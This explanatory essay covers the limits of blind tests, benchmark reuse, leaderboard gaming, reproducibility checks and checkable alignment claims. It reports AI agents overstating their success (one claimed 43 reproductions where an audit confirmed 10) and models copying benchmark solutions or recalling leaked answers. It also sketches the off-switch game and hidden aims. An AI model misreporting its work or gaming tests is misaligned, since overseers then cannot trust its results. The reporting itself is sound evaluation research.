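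In 2024, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Scores for single proteins hardly rose, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions are now about as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. A blind test can't distinguish between methods that are more accurate than the measurements used to score them. For three targets, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structure.

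The organizers therefore looked for harder targets in 2026, including immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to the molecule it recognizes. As a rule of thumb, they considered a structure probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, could model it well. Choosing harder targets keeps the test useful but makes average scores hard to compare between rounds.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on November 30. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and chooses among the structures they produce. The news came from the supercomputing center and gave rankings without scores. A team can come first even if every entry is poor, so the ranking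 does not show that anyone can now predict immune complexes reliably. In 2024, scores were poor for three of the eight immune complexes.

CASP costs little for the number of predictions it tests. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records an award of $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year. Two years at that rate would cost about $1.3 million, or about $10 for each prediction submitted in 2024. This estimate excludes the assessors' time and the laboratory work behind the targets. The grant's project period ended in May 2025, although CASP's website still lists the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor.

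The program can score another thousand predictions of the same protein with almost no extra work, but a new target requires a laboratory to determine another structure. CASP can therefore keep up with a rapid increase in prediction methods, but not with a similar increase in claims about different proteins.

### A noisier target from drug discovery

The 2024 round also included a problem from drug discovery. Chemists want to know where a small molecule will sit on a protein and how strongly it will bind. The companies Roche and Idorsia supplied data on known drug targets, including 189 structures of molecules attached to the protein autotaxin. Some of the structures came with measurements of binding strength.

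Such measurements vary from one experiment to another, so even a perfect method would not match them exactly. The assessors used Kendall's tau, which checks whether the prediction puts the stronger binder first in every pair of molecules. It is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. Random guessing gives about 0 and a perfect order gives 1.

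Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of just 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The organizers then gave participants the measured structures and let them try again, but the predictions did not improve, so errors in the molecules' positions were probably not the main problem.

Predictions of position were more successful, but the success rate depends on how much error is allowed. AlphaFold3 had a median error of just over 1 ångström. Specialists usually count anything within 2.5 ångströms as a success, so more than half of its predictions would pass. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this limit is strict enough for a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and suggest 1 ångström, which about half of the predictions would fail to meet.

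### The best of a hundred equal systems

Machine learning researchers usually divide an existing dataset rather than wait for new experiments. They train their systems on one part and keep the rest as a held-out test set. Scoring a system on this set takes seconds, so people can try a great many systems on it.

Suppose 100 systems answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. A test has 1,000 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy by luck, is:

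```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points
```

Most of the systems will score within two or three points of 50%. But the highest of 100 independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 54% even though it is only guessing. Someone who sees only that score may be impressed, because a single guessing system would reach 54% less than 1% of the time.

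| Equally good systems tried | Expected excess of the best score, 1,000 questions | Expected excess, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |

An AI agent that tries 1,000 variants of a method overnight can produce an apparent improvement of five points by chance alone. The effect is usually smaller in practice because similar variants tend to fail on the same questions. Researchers can remove it by scoring the best variant again on fresh questions, where a system that only guesses should fall back to about 50%. If they have no fresh questions, they should at least report how many variants they tried.

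### Using one test set many times

The error can grow much larger when people use their scores to design the next system. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them evenly between a training set and a held-out set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

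An imaginary analyst looked for variables correlated with the label and kept only those whose correlation was large enough, and in the same direction, in both the training set and the held-out set. This meant the held-out set was used to choose the variables. A classifier that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out set, but 50% on fresh data. Each variable alone would have been right on only about 50.6% of the held-out examples, by luck, but combining 500 of them added these small chance advantages together.

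Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst can study the training set freely and then ask, for example, how accurate a classifier is. Thresholdout compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets and returns the training figure unless the two differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold. In that case, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The analyst then knows that the classifier has overfitted, meaning that it has learned chance patterns in the training data, but learns little about the held-out examples.

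With n held-out examples, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted classifiers grows more slowly than n². It prevented the false 63% accuracy in the experiment with pure noise. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the numbers slightly informative, the analyst could still build a good classifier. But they used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so its guarantee does not cover these runs.

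Public competitions have a similar problem because a leaderboard gives each team a score after every submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. A team submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. In a simulation using the leaderboard rules of Kaggle, a competition platform, the combined list's score rose with the number of submissions, but its accuracy on 8,000 other questions stayed at about 50%.

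The Ladder is a rule that gives a team a new score only if its submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Teams therefore learn almost nothing about the answers from small accidental gains. The ordinary leaderboard's error under the attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log k. If k rises from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's error increases tenfold, while the Ladder's worst-case error increases by about a quarter.

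Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition. The rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, because the teams had hardly overfitted to the leaderboard. As an explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that people unknowingly follow the Ladder's rule when they use a test set only to check whether their latest system clearly beats their last one.

A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A competition open to thousands of AI agents would therefore need a reliable way to tell which ones belong to the same team.

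### New versions of two famous test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this reuse had inflated the scores. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The new ImageNet pictures came from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid workers checked them under the original instructions.

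Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best system dropped from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, luck could explain a difference of only about one point.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest images from their candidates, they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. The details don't support overuse of the old test sets as an explanation. If researchers had been fitting their systems to the old images, the newer systems should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. Instead, they tended to lose less, and the order of the systems hardly changed.

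The old test sets were therefore good for telling which of two systems was better. Their absolute scores were much less dependable, because small differences in how people chose the images could change a score by more than ten points. A claim that one system beat another on ImageNet was more reliable than a claim that a system recognizes 83% of such images.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

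Selection can also be hidden. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

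The team entered two identical copies of a model under different names to measure the effect of luck. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, correctly attributed the difference to statistical noise, because both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that can test many versions and publish only one can choose the one whose score noise raised the most.

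The two sides disagree about how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues ran simulations in which it raised the best score by 50 points or more. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gain depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive.

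The earlier calculation gives a figure between the two. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, and their scores as uncertain as those of the identical copies, the top scorer would have looked about 22 points better than it was. More votes would have reduced this exaggeration. If the versions differed in quality, part of the gain would have been real, because testing would have helped Meta find a better model.

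Singh and colleagues had a stake in the leaderboard. Several worked at Cohere, which competes on it, and they disclosed this. Their main recommendation was to publish every score, including those of private versions. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several versions privately. But a score based on votes cast before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, which is the same remedy as scoring a winner on fresh questions.

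### Leaked answers and wrong grading

A hidden test can fail because the answers have leaked, or because the program that grades it is wrong. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from bugs in public software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code before the fix, and must write its own fix. A program then runs tests on it that the model has not seen.

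OpenAI had created this version in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers reviewing each task. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many unfair tasks remained. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

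| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer happened to choose that name, but the description never mentions it, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

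About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a good programmer could fail through no fault of their own.

A model could still pass such tasks if it had seen the answers. The bugs and their fixes had been public for years, and AI companies train their models on public code. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter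 might have been added in a later version of the software.

The two faults made each other worse. Where the tests required an unstated detail, a model that remembered the original fix had an advantage over one that was just good at programming. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review led by AI agents found 27.4% of them broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

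Even on the lower count, a model that failed every broken task could have scored at most 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The model may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

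Tests that are too strict lower the filter's q (the share of right answers that pass), and tests that are too weak raise its f (the false acceptance rate). If there is a leak, the model's answer may be correct, but it doesn't show that the model could solve a similar problem it had not seen.

Organizers can reduce leaks by keeping a test set private, but outsiders then can't check the grading for faults. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organizations that hide part or all of their evaluations. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified only because it could inspect the tasks and tests. CASP largely avoids this problem by keeping its answers secret during the test and publishing them afterwards, but it needs new answers for every round.

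### What a good score leaves open

A good score on a sound blind test supports a fairly narrow claim. For example, the pneumonia program that got 920 of 1,000 X-rays right is probably between 90% and 94% accurate on X-rays from the same source.

Even a small change in the source of the data can lower the score. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the source of their images exactly, and accuracy still fell by more than ten points on ImageNet. The drug-discovery results from CASP may also overstate how well the methods would work on new drugs, because the companies' proteins were well known and many of the molecules contained fragments that already appeared in public structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which such methods did much worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule.

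A score also does not explain why a method works. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents that write code could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but much worse when they could not. Much of their success therefore depended on finding related proteins, though the good score alone might have suggested that they understood how proteins fold. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, so a scientist with a new protein could not rely on their choice.

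Researchers can test an explanation by working out what else it predicts. If a method succeeds because it finds related proteins, it should do badly on proteins with no known relatives, and the organizers of a blind test can include such proteins as targets. The organizers have to think of that explanation before they choose the targets, because a program that compares structures does not produce explanations.

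## Rerunning and recomputing machine learning results

Suppose a machine learning paper reports that a new training method raised a language model's test score from 70% to 72%. Even if the test is sound, the authors may have miscounted, evaluated the wrong model or run faulty training code. A reader can check for these mistakes in several ways. The quickest takes seconds but relies on most of the authors' work being right, while the slowest repeats the whole experiment.

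### What each check costs

If the authors publish the model's answer to every test question, anyone can recompute the 72% on a laptop. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of AI benchmark scores, provides one command that recomputes its results from a fixed copy of the data, and each table shows how far the result deviates from the archived value. A match rules out mistakes in arithmetic and copying, but the saved answers could still have come from the wrong model.

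The next check is to rerun the test on the released model, which requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion weights would therefore need 7 × 10¹⁶ operations for a test of 10,000 questions, each 500 tokens long. An H100, a chip widely used in data centers, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the test would take about three minutes and cost about ten cents at $2 an hour. Long answers and less efficient software could raise that to several dollars. A matching score shows that the released model performs as reported, but not that the new training method is responsible.

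Checking the method means training the model again, which requires the authors' code and data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training the same model on 2 trillion tokens would take about 58,000 hours on an H100 and cost nearly $120,000. Many academic experiments are far smaller. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by choosing the cheapest experiment that supports each paper's main claim. They excluded experiments estimated to need more than 96 H100-hours, so the computing for each should cost at most $192.

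If the authors published no code, the reader has to rebuild the experiment from the paper. Rebuilding takes about as much computing as a rerun, but Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, estimate that the work takes an expert at least several days. A matching result is stronger evidence than a successful rerun because a new program is unlikely to contain the same bug. However, papers often leave out details. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a human team that spent about 45 hours rebuilding the analysis in a 1996 paper. The team found some variables ambiguous. It warned that people might choose whichever definition matched the published numbers, and a match obtained that way is much weaker evidence.

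A theorem needs a different check, which requires a formal statement and proof:

| Check | What the authors must publish | Typical cost | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a table | Saved outputs and scoring script | Seconds on a laptop | The numbers follow from the outputs |
| Evaluate the model | Weights, test data and evaluation code | Cents to dollars for a small model | The released model gets the reported score |
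| Rerun the training | Training code and data | Up to $192 for the NeurIPS experiments, nearly $120,000 for the 7-billion-weight model | The code produces the reported result |
| Rebuild the experiment | Data and a full description | The same computing, plus days of expert work | The result does not depend on the authors' code |
| Check a theorem in Lean | Formal statement and proof | Seconds to hours, after a formalization that may cost thousands of dollars | The formal statement follows from its assumptions |

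Which check is possible often depends on what authors release. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to sort 687 papers from the same conference. It classified 33% as having code, data and weights, 44% as lacking the weights and 13% as lacking the code. The rest reported no experiments or depended on material that the classifier could not get.

### Why a rerun gives a different number

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, and a different seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score.

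Even the same seed may not give the same result on different hardware, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that add numbers in a different order therefore get slightly different sums, and the differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

The software and settings can change too. Some agents Salunkhe and colleagues tested failed because the software they needed had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. For seven papers, the released model's documentation or configuration file gave a different setting from the one in the paper. Datasets collected from the web can also lose items as pages disappear.

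Experiments that use a company's model over the internet depend on the company keeping that model available. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of predicting which papers conferences accept, repeated some of its GPT-5.4 queries to measure how much the answers varied. The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in their main comparison but did not repeat the measurement, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.5's answers vary as much.

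### Setting the tolerance and the number of runs

Rerun results normally differ somewhat from the original, so the checker should fix a tolerance in advance. For one paper, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed a target accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and a tolerance, before any AI agent started work.

The spread between seeds gives a reasonable tolerance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across seeds. If the paper averages m runs and the checker averages r runs, a correct result will fall within this tolerance about 95% of the time:

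```
1.96 × σ × √(1/m + 1/r)
```

Suppose σ is 0.5 points and the paper averages five runs. A checker who does one run should allow a difference of 1.07 points. But if a mistake had raised the paper's score by one point, the result would still pass about 55% of the time. With 16 runs, which take 16 times the compute, the tolerance shrinks to 0.50 points and the same result would pass only about 3% of the time.

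A claim that one method beats another requires enough runs of both. Let δ be the gain that the checker wants to be able to detect. The number of runs needed for each method is about:

```
n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²
```

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good methods to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ, which statisticians call 80% power. If the gain equals the spread between seeds, then σ/δ is 1 and n is 15.7, so each method needs about 16 runs. (An exact calculation gives 17 when the checker has to estimate σ from the same runs.)

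| True gain | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| Twice the spread between seeds | 4 |
| Equal to the spread | 16 |
| Half the spread | 63 |
| A quarter of the spread | 251 |

With three runs per method, the chance of detecting a gain equal to the spread is at most about 23%. At $192 per run, comparing two methods with 16 runs each would cost about $6,000. The same comparison would cost $3.7 million for the 7-billion-weight model. A small improvement to an expensive model may therefore be impractical to confirm, even if the authors publish everything.

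### How well AI agents do the checking

AI agents are already very good at running code that is known to work. CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data, and the agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 completed all of them, and several others missed only one. In the original version, 15 tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts, such as a saved file that already contained the answer. The researchers found many of these faults only once agents were good enough to run into them.

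Most papers don't come with code that someone has already tested. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents one attempt at each of their 100 papers:

| What the authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% (14 of 34 papers) |
| Code and data | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Data only | 15% (5 of 33) |

These agents used cheaper models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best current agents would probably do better. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, including computing time but not grading. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so a lack of it was rarely the problem. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without testing any part of it against the paper's numbers.

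An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence against a paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the right procedure but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same cluster, so the cause could be the agent, the seed, the hardware or the paper itself. If all 34 results in the table's first row are correct, a filter using the best agent would reject 59% of them.

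Agents' reports of success are also unreliable. One of them, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed to have reproduced 43 papers, but an audit confirmed only 10. The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, which traced each reported number back to the run that produced it. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of the auditor's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real successes that it finds.)

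PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether agents can rebuild experiments without seeing the authors' code. It breaks 20 papers into 8,316 requirements. A fresh machine runs the agent's code, and an AI model grades the result for about $66 per attempt. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best agent met 21.0% of the requirements, weighted by importance. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for machine learning PhDs who had 48 hours.

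*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to simulations in physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents tested reached that threshold. Comparing these scores with the 21.0% on PaperBench would not measure progress, because the tasks differ too much.

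GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but 53% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. In one task, about a device that couples light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for showing that the output supported the claim. A program that runs without errors and prints plausible numbers may still simulate the wrong device.

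Agents can save people time even when they can't work alone. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized study in which five of them made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers. The 25 attempts without an agent took 2.1 times as long as those with one, and five of them reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The study did not establish whether the reproductions were correct.

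### What the study of 103 teams measured

A larger randomized study seems to show that AI is poor at this work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a social science paper with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

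| Type of team | Teams that reproduced the results | Average number of major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1.70 |
| AI-assisted | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0.74 |
| AI-led | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0.23 |

The percentages are the shares of teams that ran the original authors' code and got numbers in line with the paper. They do not measure how many social science papers are reproducible, because the organizers had already reproduced every selected result. The difference between 94% and 91% could easily be due to chance.

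The 37% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used ChatGPT with models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Members of AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper or look at its code and data. They had to upload files to ChatGPT and follow its instructions, whereas a current agent can install software, run code and correct its own mistakes.

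Some of the papers contained coding errors that the organizers knew about, such as wrongly merged datasets. Running the faulty code still reproduced the published numbers, and teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average.

Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study at ten leading economics journals. If agents can rerun a study for tens of dollars, a journal could spend more of its budget on people who read the code.

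### Theory papers

Many machine learning papers prove theorems about learning instead of reporting experiments. A generalization bound, for example, limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to choose it. Suppose someone fixes a list of M models in advance and tests them all on n examples. With probability at least 1 − d, every model on the list satisfies:

```
|error on new data − error on the n examples| ≤ √( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )
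```

With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and d at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Lean can check a proof of this bound completely. But the theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new data, and no proof can establish that for a real dataset.

A correct bound can also be useless. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If M is that large and n is a million, the bound is about 7,400 percentage points, although an error rate can't exceed 100%. Theorists often get tighter bounds with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Tan and Syrgkanis list several Lean libraries for such results and adapted one for their own work.

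Tan and Syrgkanis's library, Causalean, covers methods for estimating cause and effect. It has 8,179 definitions and theorems in about 302,000 lines. CausalSmith, the research system built around it, chooses a topic, proposes a theorem, formalizes and proves it, and writes a paper. Lemmas that look reusable go back into the library. Tan and Syrgkanis recorded 144 runs. The main result closes a gap in an earlier paper.

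CausalSmith compares each formal statement with the claim in words, but an AI model writes both, so the comparison can show that they agree but not that they express what a human researcher meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a related tool that avoids this problem by asking the paper's authors whenever a statement is ambiguous or a repair would change a main result.

The tool's developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, five of seven results were wrong as printed, and in another, 15 of 29 needed revision. The first paper gives a formula for the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions. Its proof relied on an unstated condition, and the tool constructed a counterexample in which the formula gives 3/2 although the true effect is 3/4. The authors added the missing conditions and weakened some other results, and Lean then accepted proofs of all seven. Rerunning a simulation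 would not have exposed the gap if the simulated data satisfied the missing condition.

### Training runs that few can repeat

Almost no one can afford to retrain a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Even with 50,000 chips, it would take almost two months. Testing a change to the training method with 16 runs with the change and 16 without it would cost over $4 billion.

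A cheaper option is to repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. Suppose a company saves the weights at 1,000 points during training and gives an auditor its code and data. The auditor starts from a saved point, trains to the next one and compares the weights, allowing for rounding. Checking 20 of the 1,000 segments would cost about $2.8 million. If the company had falsified 10% of the segments, the auditor would have an 88% chance of selecting at least one. If it had falsified only one segment, perhaps by slipping test questions into the training data, the chance would be 2%.

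Few companies would give outsiders this much access. For most frontier models, outsiders can only send test questions to the finished model through the company's service. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), most benchmark scores for frontier models come from the companies that make them, and independent checks follow weeks or months after release. These checks can confirm a model's score but not a claim about how the company achieved it.

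### Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

Cryptography lets people check a computation without repeating it or seeing the secret data it uses. A company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from a model's weights that ties the company to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it does not reveal the weights. These are called proofs of inference, where inference means running a trained model.

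A neural network's main work is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Like factoring, this is much easier to check than to do. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices A and B in the standard way takes 10¹² multiplications. To check a claimed product C, one can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. A wrong C passes each test at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent tests is less than one in a million. Together, the 20 tests take less than 1% of the original work. Cryptographic systems use related ideas so that the checker doesn't need to see the matrices.

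Producing the proof is the slow part. The proof systems use exact equations over whole numbers, which are poorly suited to a neural network's rounded arithmetic. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, while the pass itself normally takes a fraction of a second. Kaizen, a system from the same year that proves training, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. A checker could verify its proof in about 0.13 seconds, but proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Newer systems may be much faster, but proving frontier-scale training would require an enormous improvement.

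Even if proofs took little compute to produce, a company could still mislead readers in some ways. A proof of inference does not show that the test questions were absent from the training data. A proof of training could also cover the data, but a company could train ten models with different seeds and publish the proof only for the one with the best score.

### Fair baselines, causes and general claims

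A baseline is an existing method that authors compare with their own. Suppose they try 200 combinations of settings for the new method, use the default settings for the baseline, and report a two-point gain. Anyone who reruns their code will get the same gain, however many seeds they use. Tuning both methods equally might make the gain disappear, but somebody has to decide whether "equally" means the same number of trials or the same amount of computing. Somebody also has to know which older methods belong in the comparison.

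Explanations are harder to check. Suppose the authors attribute the gain to a new component that helps the model use earlier parts of a text. They remove the component, and the score falls. But if the component also made the model 10% larger, the extra size could explain the gain. A researcher can test this by making the old model 10% larger. A computer can run that comparison as easily as the original one, but, as with blind tests, somebody has to think of the rival explanation first.

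A claim that a method is better in general also covers datasets and model sizes that nobody has tried. Salunkhe and colleagues targeted the cheapest experiments, and a match on one of those confirms only that result, while a paper usually emphasizes its largest model or full set of tests. Testing on more datasets helps support the general claim, but adding seeds doesn't, since even 16 runs on one dataset test the method only on that dataset. If a method wins on nine out of ten datasets drawn at random from a large collection, the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins across the collection runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. But authors rarely choose datasets at random, and they may have left out the ones on which their method lost.

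## Sorting alignment claims by how far a machine can check them

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Its papers contain theorems, test scores and claims about what happens inside a model, and a machine can check some of these much further than others. Three questions about a claim give a good idea of how far:

- Is it about some inputs or all of them? One conversation is enough to show that a model sometimes lies. The claim that it never lies covers every conversation it could have.
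- Is it about a measured quantity or a concept? A script can count how often a model's answers contradict each other. People have to decide whether those contradictions amount to deception.
- Is it about a model that exists or about future ones? Nobody can run a test on a model that nobody has built.

| Example of a claim | Inputs | Subject | Model | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
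| An ideal agent would let people switch it off | All | Defined quantity | Imaginary | The proof |
| No small change to this photo alters the network's answer | All in a small region | Measured quantity | Existing | The whole claim, if the network is small enough |
| This model can cheat on a programming task | One | Measured quantity, if the rules define cheating | Existing | The whole claim |
| This model cheats in 4% of test runs | A sample | The same | Existing | The rate on that test |
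| This part of the network produces deception | Usually a sample | Concept | Existing | What happens when someone changes that part |
| This model has no hidden aim | All | Concept | Existing | Only narrower claims |
| This training method will work on stronger models | A sample or all | Either | Future | Results on today's models |

### Theorems about ideal agents

Some alignment papers prove theorems about agents that follow exact mathematical rules. One example is the off-switch game, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2017. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The action is worth U to the human, and U is negative if the action does harm. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U. If the human does know U, and allows the action only when U is positive, then:

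```
E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)
```

E stands for the average over the robot's uncertainty. The left side is the value of letting the human decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Suppose U is +10 with 60% probability and −10 with 40% probability. Acting is then worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and letting the human decide is worth 6.

A kernel can check a proof of this inequality, but not the assumption that real people know U. If the human misjudges the action 30% of the time, letting the human decide is worth only 3, and above 40% the robot does better by ignoring the human. The theorem also assumes that the robot already has the right goal, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

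*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), a blog post that recommends Lean for overseeing AI, proposes that the machine should check the answer and people should check the question. For a theorem about agents, people have two questions to check. A statement audit can settle whether the code expresses the theorem in the paper. Whether a language model resembles the agent in the theorem is an empirical question, and experts may disagree about it for years.

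### Proofs about a particular network

Neural network verification proves that a given network has some property for every input in a region. The most common property is robustness. For example, if a network recognises a stop sign in a photo, the verifier tries to prove that it would still do so after any change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel, which covers too many possible photos to test one by one.

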